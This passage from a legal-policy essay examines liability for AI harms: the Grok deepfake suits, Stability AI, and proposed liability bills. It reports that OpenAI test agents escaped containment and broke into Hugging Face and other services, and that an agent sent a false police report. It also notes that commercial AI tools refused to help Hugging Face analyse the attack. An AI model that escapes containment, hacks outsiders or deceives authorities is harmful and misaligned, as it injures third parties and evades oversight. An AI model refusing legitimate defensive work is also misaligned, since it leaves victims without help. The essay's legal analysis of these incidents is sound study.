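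The plaintiffs' best evidence is that Stability AI had already released a safer model. In 2022 it removed sexual content from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Some users complained of censorship, and the version was unpopular. The plaintiffs allege that the company then weakened the restrictions to win users back. Stability AI says any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

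Like the immobilisers that Hyundai and Kia fitted in Canada, Version 2 suggests that the safer design was practical. Its unpopularity could help either side. If the filtering also made ordinary pictures worse, jurors applying the risk-utility test would have to count that as lost usefulness, but they may give the loss little weight if people mainly missed the pornography. Stability AI could also argue that the harm was caused by changes the app's makers made to the model.

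### Terms of service, Texas and pseudonyms

xAI has so far mainly contested where and how the January suit should proceed. It asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. It said the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about the terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. xAI also wanted to pause the case during related criminal proceedings.

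Pitts heard these arguments in San Jose on July 30, 2026. That day he let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On September 28 he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

In August, another judge in the same district had rejected a similar request in a privacy suit by Grok user Austin Skaggs. She found that Skaggs "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the Texas clause, according to PPC Land's *xai loses texas venue bid*. Her ruling concerned Grok's terms, not X's, and xAI told Pitts that three judges in the district had enforced X's clause.

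St. Clair has been less successful. After she sued xAI in New York, the company sued her in Texas, claiming that her suit broke its terms. She called this "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*). xAI argues that she is bound by terms it updated the day after she notified the company, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

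None of these rulings dealt with arbitration, dismissal or class certification. They leave open whether Grok is defective and whether xAI owed these people a duty.

xAI's conduct elsewhere suggests that it will blame the users. In July it sued one of them over child abuse images, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. Suing that user is consistent with defending itself, but it does not make the user a superseding cause. In California a foreseeable crime does not have that effect, and xAI would struggle to call this one unforeseeable after December 2025.

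Legislators have begun to regulate the tool as well as the user. On August 1 Minnesota banned apps and websites that let people make sexual images of others without consent, with fines of $500,000 (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). xAI asked a federal judge to block the law, but he refused, noting that the company did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). The decision was preliminary and does not help anyone prove a defect, but it weakens the argument that only the person who typed the request can be responsible.

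### Who made the picture?

Section 230 covers only content that others supply, so xAI can argue that the user supplied everything that made the result unlawful by choosing the photograph and typing the request. A Grok prompt is an open text box, like the one the statute protected on the flatmate website.

But the flatmate website displayed what its users had typed, whereas Grok produces something new. The teenagers' lawyers stress that the photographs were lawful until Grok altered them, and that the user controls none of the steps between the request and the picture. Grok supplies the body, which someone using ordinary editing software would have to find or paint. xAI has a weak case under the usual test of whether a service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The user's contribution does not change that, because content can have more than one creator under the statute.

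xAI's position would be stronger if the complaint were about what happened to the pictures afterwards. Section 230 would normally protect X from liability for users who copied and reposted them. Doe's lawyers mostly avoid this problem by complaining that Grok published the picture from its own account and had no way to delete it. Google shows how much this can matter. On the day Pitts kept the Grok case in California, another federal judge there dismissed a proposed class action over scam apps in Google's store under Section 230, though the plaintiffs may amend it (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Other companies had supplied those apps.

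The statute also has an exception for some sex-trafficking claims, which may explain why the teenagers included such a claim. The claim will be hard to prove because they must persuade a court that making and trading altered pictures amounts to sex trafficking. Miller (2026) sees the March suit as a possible test of Section 230 as a whole in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*.

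### Injury to people who never used Grok

Never having used Grok is not a serious obstacle to a product liability claim by someone who appears in one of these pictures. A child could sue over a parked Volkswagen bus, and Judge Chhabria let people sue Apple after others had tracked them with AirTags. Not being a customer can even help, because someone who never opened an account never accepted the Texas clause.

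The kind of harm Doe alleges is a bigger problem for her claim, because strict liability developed around physical injury. She alleges distress, harassment, lost privacy and damage to her reputation, and her only stated financial loss is about five hours of unpaid work. Judge Chhabria allowed claims for emotional harm in the AirTag case but called the decision close. xAI can also argue that an altered picture, unlike a stalker who knows where someone lives, poses no physical danger.

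The teenagers have stronger evidence of injury. One sought medical help because she could not sleep, and another needed special arrangements at school. A court worried about compensating every insult made with a photo editor could limit recovery to serious distress like theirs, much as the EU directive limits it to medically recognised illness. That limit would exclude many of the women in the January class, who may have suffered a loss of dignity without becoming ill.

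The January suit's other claims fit that loss better, but each has a weakness. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and a picture Grok posts beneath a request to undress someone is plainly artificial. The picture becomes more deceptive once somebody shares it without the request, and Doe says nothing on hers marked it as fake. California's right of publicity covers the commercial use of a person's likeness and allows damages of at least $750. xAI will probably answer that it never put Doe in an advertisement. Her lawyers argue that the ability to make such pictures sold subscriptions.

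Under a federal law, each child who suffers personal injury from an offence involving abuse images can claim $150,000. But the company must have acted knowingly, and perhaps no employee saw the images that Grok made. The stepfather's case helps the plaintiffs on this point because xAI reported him once, in February. The company allegedly left the abusive images and his IP address out of the report, then ignored investigators' requests for the IP address. The claim for failure to report may still fail, because the national centre that receives such reports has said that the law does not require companies to include enough information to act on.

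Congress has so far focused on the people who make and share the images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made publishing them a crime and required platforms to remove them, but it does not provide damages for victims. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims collect between $150,000 and $250,000 from individuals (Baldocchi, *Defective by Design?*). An individual such as a stepfather or classmate may not have that much money, which is one reason to sue the company.

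### One safeguard policy for everyone

The Grok plaintiffs have a better chance of certification than the AirTag victims whose class Chhabria rejected. xAI decided centrally whether to check finished pictures, so evidence about that decision applies to everyone whose picture Grok made in the same period. Causation is also simpler, because a filter that blocks a picture prevents all the harm from it, whereas a faster AirTag alert might not have helped a particular victim. If xAI kept the requests, an expert could run a sample through a rival's filters and count how many requests they would have stopped.

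The fixed sums also provide a formula for calculating damages, which the AirTag victims lacked. To take two hypothetical class sizes, the January class could claim at least $75 million under the publicity law if it had 100,000 members, and a class of 2,000 minors could claim $300 million under the federal law. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that xAI broke each law, and anyone seeking more for distress would need to give individual evidence.

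Differences over consent could divide the January class. Baldocchi cites an analysis that traced the trend to adult creators who asked Grok for sexual images of themselves. Those creators do not belong in the class, and xAI could demand evidence about who else had consented. The word "revealing" is also vague, since it might cover an ordinary swimsuit. The March class avoids the issue of consent because a child cannot consent to such an image. Its federal claims are also governed by the same law nationwide, whereas the January plaintiffs need the court to apply California law to people in every state.

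Many members of either class may never learn that they belong to it. xAI's records may show who requested a picture, but not who is in it. One Tennessee teenager found out only because an anonymous Instagram user told her.

A judge could certify a class for only the common questions about xAI's conduct and leave individual harm for later, as the teenagers' lawyers propose as a fallback. A class seeking a court order may also be easier to justify than it was for AirTags, because anyone with a photograph online could still be targeted. xAI could reply that it has fixed the problem. When NPR asked a free version of Grok to put a woman in a bikini, the images failed to load, but this test does not show what a paying user would have received.

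The class against Stability AI looks much harder to certify. Different apps use different versions of its model, app makers may have changed the safeguards, and no central record links each picture to the version that produced it.

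## AI agents' own acts, and proposals to make developers pay

xAI can blame the users who asked Grok for sexual images. OpenAI had no user to blame in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little human supervision.

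OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21 and said it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Its staff later stressed that the agents had acted in a way the company "did not intend", as Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. By late July OpenAI had found that its agents had breached four other services.

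### Claims when nothing was sold

Strict product liability fits this incident badly because it applies to products that a company sells or otherwise supplies commercially, and OpenAI was running these agents itself in an internal test. The new EU directive would not help either, because a company has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, and only individuals, not companies, can claim.

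A negligence claim does not require a sale. Hugging Face could argue that anyone who tests an AI's hacking ability with weakened safeguards must take reasonable care to keep the AI out of other people's computers. Foreseeability would be unusually easy to show, because the obvious danger of such a test is that the AI will hack something. OpenAI also could not point to a third party's crime, such as a thief's or stalker's, as a superseding cause.

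Security researchers blamed human error, particularly OpenAI's apparent failure to isolate the test environment properly, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The article suggests that, if so, OpenAI "owes an apology rather than a fund". But under tort law, human error would strengthen the case for compensation, because an engineer's careless mistake is the ordinary basis of a negligence claim. OpenAI would have a good defence if no reasonable precaution could have prevented the escape.

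The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, since Hugging Face's losses probably consist mostly of the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. The economic loss rule could block a claim for those costs. In 2019 California's highest court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas storage site recover the income they lost when residents moved away. Hugging Face could reply that its case is different because the agents interfered with its own servers. Courts have not settled when such an intrusion counts as property damage.

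A negligence claim may not cover Hugging Face's losses. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. But the defendant must have entered the computer intentionally, and OpenAI meant to run a test, not to enter Hugging Face's network. The statute also rules out claims for negligently designed software.

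If human employees had broken in while doing their jobs, their employer would often have been liable. Forlini writes that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents are separate entities or an extension of the company. Treating an agent as a tool would prevent OpenAI from blaming it, but would not prove that OpenAI intended the break-in.

### Why Hugging Face sent a bill

Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build defences against cyberattacks with. When The Next Web reported the demands in July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either.

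Delangue said he wanted the whole research community to study the incident, and a lawsuit would have been a poor way to achieve that. OpenAI might have had to hand over the records, but a judge would probably have let it keep them confidential because they show how its models behave with fewer safeguards. Damages would have covered only the losses Hugging Face could prove, which may have been far less than $100 million. For comparison, experts told Forlini that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation was worth between $4 million and $15 million.

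Delangue had also praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios, and a lawsuit might have ended that cooperation. But OpenAI was free to refuse requests, whereas regulators can demand records. On October 14, the US Federal Trade Commission sought documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Documents given to a regulator do not automatically become public, so the FTC's request may not give researchers what Delangue wanted.

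### A suit to stop development

On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which lists Irreplaceable Education Fund as the first plaintiff, opens with the July escape and also cites an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

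The nonprofits want a court to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The law allows a court to order a company to stop a practice or return money, but not to award damages. That suits plaintiffs who want to prevent a catastrophe, since compensation might be impossible afterwards.

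According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- building artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them;
- putting advanced systems into use although they could cause a catastrophe;
- putting systems into use that break into outsiders' computers;
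- putting systems into use that their developers may be unable to contain.

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance. No court had ruled on any of it by mid-November.

The hacking claim is the easiest to connect to an existing law, but California's computer crime statute generally requires the offender to act knowingly. No statute clearly prohibits developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to rely there on the vaguer word "unfair" or on nuisance law.

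Standing, the right to bring the case, could be a problem too. Since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 California's highest court ruled that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it diverted to respond to a practice, but not time it spent on the lawsuit. An organisation that already existed to campaign about AI might struggle to show that it diverted any staff time.

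Public nuisance claims have a better chance in California than in Oklahoma. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. But that paint was already poisoning children, while the worst harms in the AI complaint have not happened. A private plaintiff in a public nuisance case must also have suffered a kind of injury that the rest of the public did not.

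The nonprofits rely heavily on warnings from the companies' leaders, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements make it hard to call the danger unforeseeable, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous or that a particular practice breaks the law.

Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to order a company not to develop superintelligence. California courts can decline to act under the Unfair Competition Law if they would have to decide complex economic policy. "Superintelligence" also has no agreed definition, so a company might not know when it was breaking the order. Developers in other countries could continue developing it.

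Florida may have a better chance of obtaining an order because a state attorney general does not have to show the same kind of private loss. The state has asked for a ruling that the marketing and sale of ChatGPT are a public nuisance (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In September it also sought an order to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume without more safeguards (Bot Mutiny). It can argue that this pause makes an order unnecessary, but the pause is voluntary and OpenAI could end it at any time.

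Companies that slow down together also risk being sued for it. A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A court order against each company would not depend on such an agreement.

### What lawmakers would do about misuse

A levy charged regardless of fault could pay for public costs, but most recent US proposals focus on the developer's conduct or make it easier to sue. These proposals differ in how they treat misuse and harm that nobody intended.

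| Measure | Status | Effect on misuse or unintended acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from 2025 | Developers answer for foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, December 2026 | Developers answer for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |
| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Third parties could sue developers more easily |
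| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September 2026 | AI companies would owe a duty of care, but the draft would override state AI laws |
| AB 316 | California law since January 2026 | Defendants cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| RISE Act | Senate bill from 2025 | Developers that disclose enough get some protection from lawsuits |

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI. In the text published by Congress.wiki, its design rule closely follows the 1998 Restatement. A plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A developer could therefore be liable for foreseeable misuse if a better safeguard was available. The claim would be hard to use for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because courts would judge the design as it was at the time of "sale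 or distribution".

The draft SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face break-in better. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was a third party, and OpenAI said the break-in was unintended. Liability would presumably not depend on a sale.

The rule's scope would depend largely on whose intentions counted. If a customer tells an agent to break into a bank, the customer intends the attack but the developer does not. The rule would cover almost every crime that customers commit with an agent if "unintended" refers to the developer, but only harm that nobody wanted if it refers to whoever gave the instructions.

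The sponsors released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. They had emphasised penalties and emergency powers when they published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Penalties may deter a company, but they do not normally compensate the people it harmed, so the liability rule matters to victims. States could still adopt stronger protections.

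The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, also concerns harm to outsiders. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as an attempt to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the bill would make it easier for injured people to seek damages.

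The effect of the Senate negotiators' draft was less certain. It combined a duty of care with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A federal duty would help victims in states where judges are reluctant to recognize one. But victims would be worse off than before if the override also covered ordinary negligence claims and they could not sue under the new federal duty.

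California's AB 316, which is already in force, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence under California law, OpenAI could not use its agents' autonomy as a defence. But the statute preserves other defences, so OpenAI could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. The statute has little effect on suits over users' misuse, because the company in those suits blames a person, not the AI. It also would not establish the intent that the federal anti-hacking statute requires.

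The RISE Act would move some responsibility away from developers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose how a model was trained. The bill was aimed at AI used by professionals such as doctors, who can check a model's answer before acting on it. That reasoning does not apply to an agent that acts before anyone checks its work.

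Another proposal, a draft described by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, would require large developers to hire independent auditors and would make the auditors immune from claims over models they had audited. The immunity might encourage auditors to take on risky clients, but an injured person could not sue an auditor that had carelessly approved a dangerous model.

### Immunity for gun makers

In 2005 Congress gave the gun industry much broader protection. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a response to suits by cities such as Cincinnati, blocks most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over other people's criminal or unlawful use of guns. Claims over a defective design can still go ahead, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, that crime counts as the only legal cause of the harm. A similar law for carmakers would have blocked many of the claims against Hyundai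 and Kia.

One exception applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation causes the harm. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court used it to let families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting sue Remington over how it had marketed its rifle. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022, before the case reached trial. The case shows that advertising can expose a company to a lawsuit even when a statute shields it from most liability for crimes committed with its products.

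The US Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had accused American gun makers of helping dealers who illegally supplied its drug cartels. The court unanimously ruled that the allegations were not enough, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and failing to police dealers was not the same as helping them break the law. Mexico also complained about military-style rifles, but the court noted that many lawful buyers wanted them too.

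AI developers could make the same argument about general-purpose models, since a feature that helps a criminal usually helps many honest users too. But the court was deciding whether the gun makers had knowingly assisted a crime, which Mexico had to prove only because the 2005 statute blocked its simpler claims. Without such a statute, someone suing an AI developer for negligence has to prove that the developer was careless, but not that it knowingly assisted a crime.

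A statute like this for AI would probably defeat the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the killing of Suzanne Adams. It would not protect OpenAI in a dispute with Hugging Face, because no criminal was using the agents.

Supporters of the gun law argue that a company should not pay for crimes that other people commit with a lawful product that worked properly. They also want to protect an industry whose products people have a constitutional right to own. The first argument applies to AI as well, but the developer of a hosted model can monitor how customers use it and change it after release, which a gun maker cannot do once a gun is sold. Immunity would give the developer less reason to use that control.

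### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The best-known economic argument for making developers pay comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because they then have a reason to prevent it.

Suppose that isolating a test of an AI's hacking skills would cost its developer $2 million. Without isolation, 50,000 online services would each have to spend $1,000 on extra protection, or $50 million in total, so the developer could prevent the harm much more cheaply. But online services already need protection from human hackers. If the test added only $20 to each service's costs, the total would be $1 million, and the services could prevent the harm more cheaply. A court would rarely have good figures for these costs.

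Calabresi later suggested the easier question of who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the answer. For an internal test, that is clearly the developer, because it chooses the safeguards and holds the records, whereas Hugging Face did not know the test was taking place. Delangue told Forlini that watching an agent's logs constantly was basic practice. The nonprofits allege that OpenAI did not discover the escape until days after it happened. If both are right, OpenAI missed a fairly inexpensive precaution.

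The answer is less clear when customers misuse a model. A bank that delays unusual transfers for a day might stop more fraud than a company that sells voice-cloning software could, and would also stop fraudsters who don't use AI. Calabresi's argument therefore supports making developers responsible for particular safeguards they can provide cheaply, but not making them pay for everything people do with their models.

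### Can developers foresee what a model will do?

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that no developer can predict every use of its model. She was opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Agents make prediction harder because they can choose harmful methods that neither the developer nor the user thought of.

In reply, Abungu (2026), who is affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that it would be unfair in personal injury cases to let developers escape liability because of unpredictability they created. On this view, much of an agent's unpredictability results from its developer's choices. Developers often favour accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can understand, and deliberately give up direct control so that agents can work alone.

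The proposed change concerns duty, which a judge usually decides before a jury hears the case. Some states make foreseeability an important part of that decision. Abungu proposes that judges in those states consider broad categories of harm, and treat physical injury from an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable. In one of the article's examples, an agent that controls home devices turns on a stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The developer might not have predicted that sequence of events, but it could have predicted that an agent with control of a stove might burn someone.

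Judges and juries would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. This limit matters because almost any injury caused by an agent fits one of the three categories. The main practical effect would be that more cases last long enough for the injured person to see the developer's documents, though careful developers would also have higher legal costs.

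The argument about choices is weaker if nobody knows how to build a more understandable agent that is nearly as useful. The developer's only real choice is then whether to release the agent at all. Blaming the developer for that choice comes close to liability without fault, which a negligence claim is not supposed to impose. A claimant would do better to identify a specific decision, such as letting the agent control a stove without limiting when the agent could turn it on.

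As Abungu explains, Maarten Herbosch thinks it should be enough that a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil would similarly have courts take a broad view of foreseeability when deciding whether an injury was too remote from the developer's conduct. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues warn that nobody knows how judges will decide these questions, and that two courts could disagree about the same accident.

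Because of the incidents of 2026, a company that tests hacking agents could hardly claim after July that it could not have imagined an escape. Abungu's proposal excludes purely financial loss, so it would still not help Hugging Face recover its costs.

### The cost to useful and open models

Li also warned that making original developers liable for misuse would discourage them from sharing their models. If a court decides that a careful developer must monitor customers and block dangerous requests, the developer of an open-weight model like Stable Diffusion cannot comply, and its safest response might be not to publish the model.

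A rule that pushed developers to block every suspicious request, or to stop publishing models, could leave victims of cyberattacks without AI help. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, commercial AI tools refused because they could not distinguish an attacker from a victim. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own servers. The model reviewed more than 17,000 actions and helped to contain the breach, according to The Next Web.

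This is a good argument for counting lost usefulness, which the risk-utility test already does, but a weaker one for immunity, because an open-weight developer can still test a model before publishing it and leave the most dangerous material out of its training data. A developer whose model gives criminals little they could not already get from other models should also have a good defence on causation.

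Liability would burden small developers more than large ones. A large company can afford lawyers and insurance for a model with 100 million users, while a university laboratory may withdraw a useful model after one threatening letter. Li was particularly concerned about small developers and academics. Lawmakers could limit a rule to the most capable models, or exempt non-commercial sharing as the EU directive does. But size and profit are imperfect guides to danger, because a small group can modify a powerful model that somebody else built.

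### Harm beyond any company's assets

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent harm from a disaster beyond what it could pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

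Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. This would make the company pay for the catastrophe it had risked, and do so while it still had the money.

Suppose a company's practices create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company has only $500 billion in assets, its expected payment is $50 million a year, and it has no financial reason to consider the other $950 million. If the same practices also lead to five smaller incidents a year, extra damages of $190 million per incident would make up the difference.

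The figures are invented, and the method depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the extra payment falls to $19 million per incident. Experts' estimates of such chances differ by much more than a factor of ten, so two juries could make very different awards for the same incident.

Existing law is another barrier. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If an incident caused $2 million in damage, a punitive award of nine times that amount would be $18 million, less than a tenth of the $190 million in the first calculation.

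Weil also suggests treating the development and deployment of the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A company that carries out such an activity can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution and sold nothing. This rule would suit an escape during testing better than product liability does, but it traditionally covers physical harm and might not cover Hugging Face's costs. Most uses of an advanced model are no more dangerous than using a word processor, so it is hard to decide which should count as abnormally dangerous.

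Weil would require developers to carry insurance as well. An insurer might insist on better testing or charge careless companies more, but only if it could estimate the risk. Nuclear power is a partial model. US reactor operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, while a 1957 law limits their total liability. This arrangement makes more money available to victims, but victims or taxpayers still bear any loss above the limit.

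Shavell argued that safety rules work better than liability when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. The draft SAFE AI Act takes that approach by letting the government block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.
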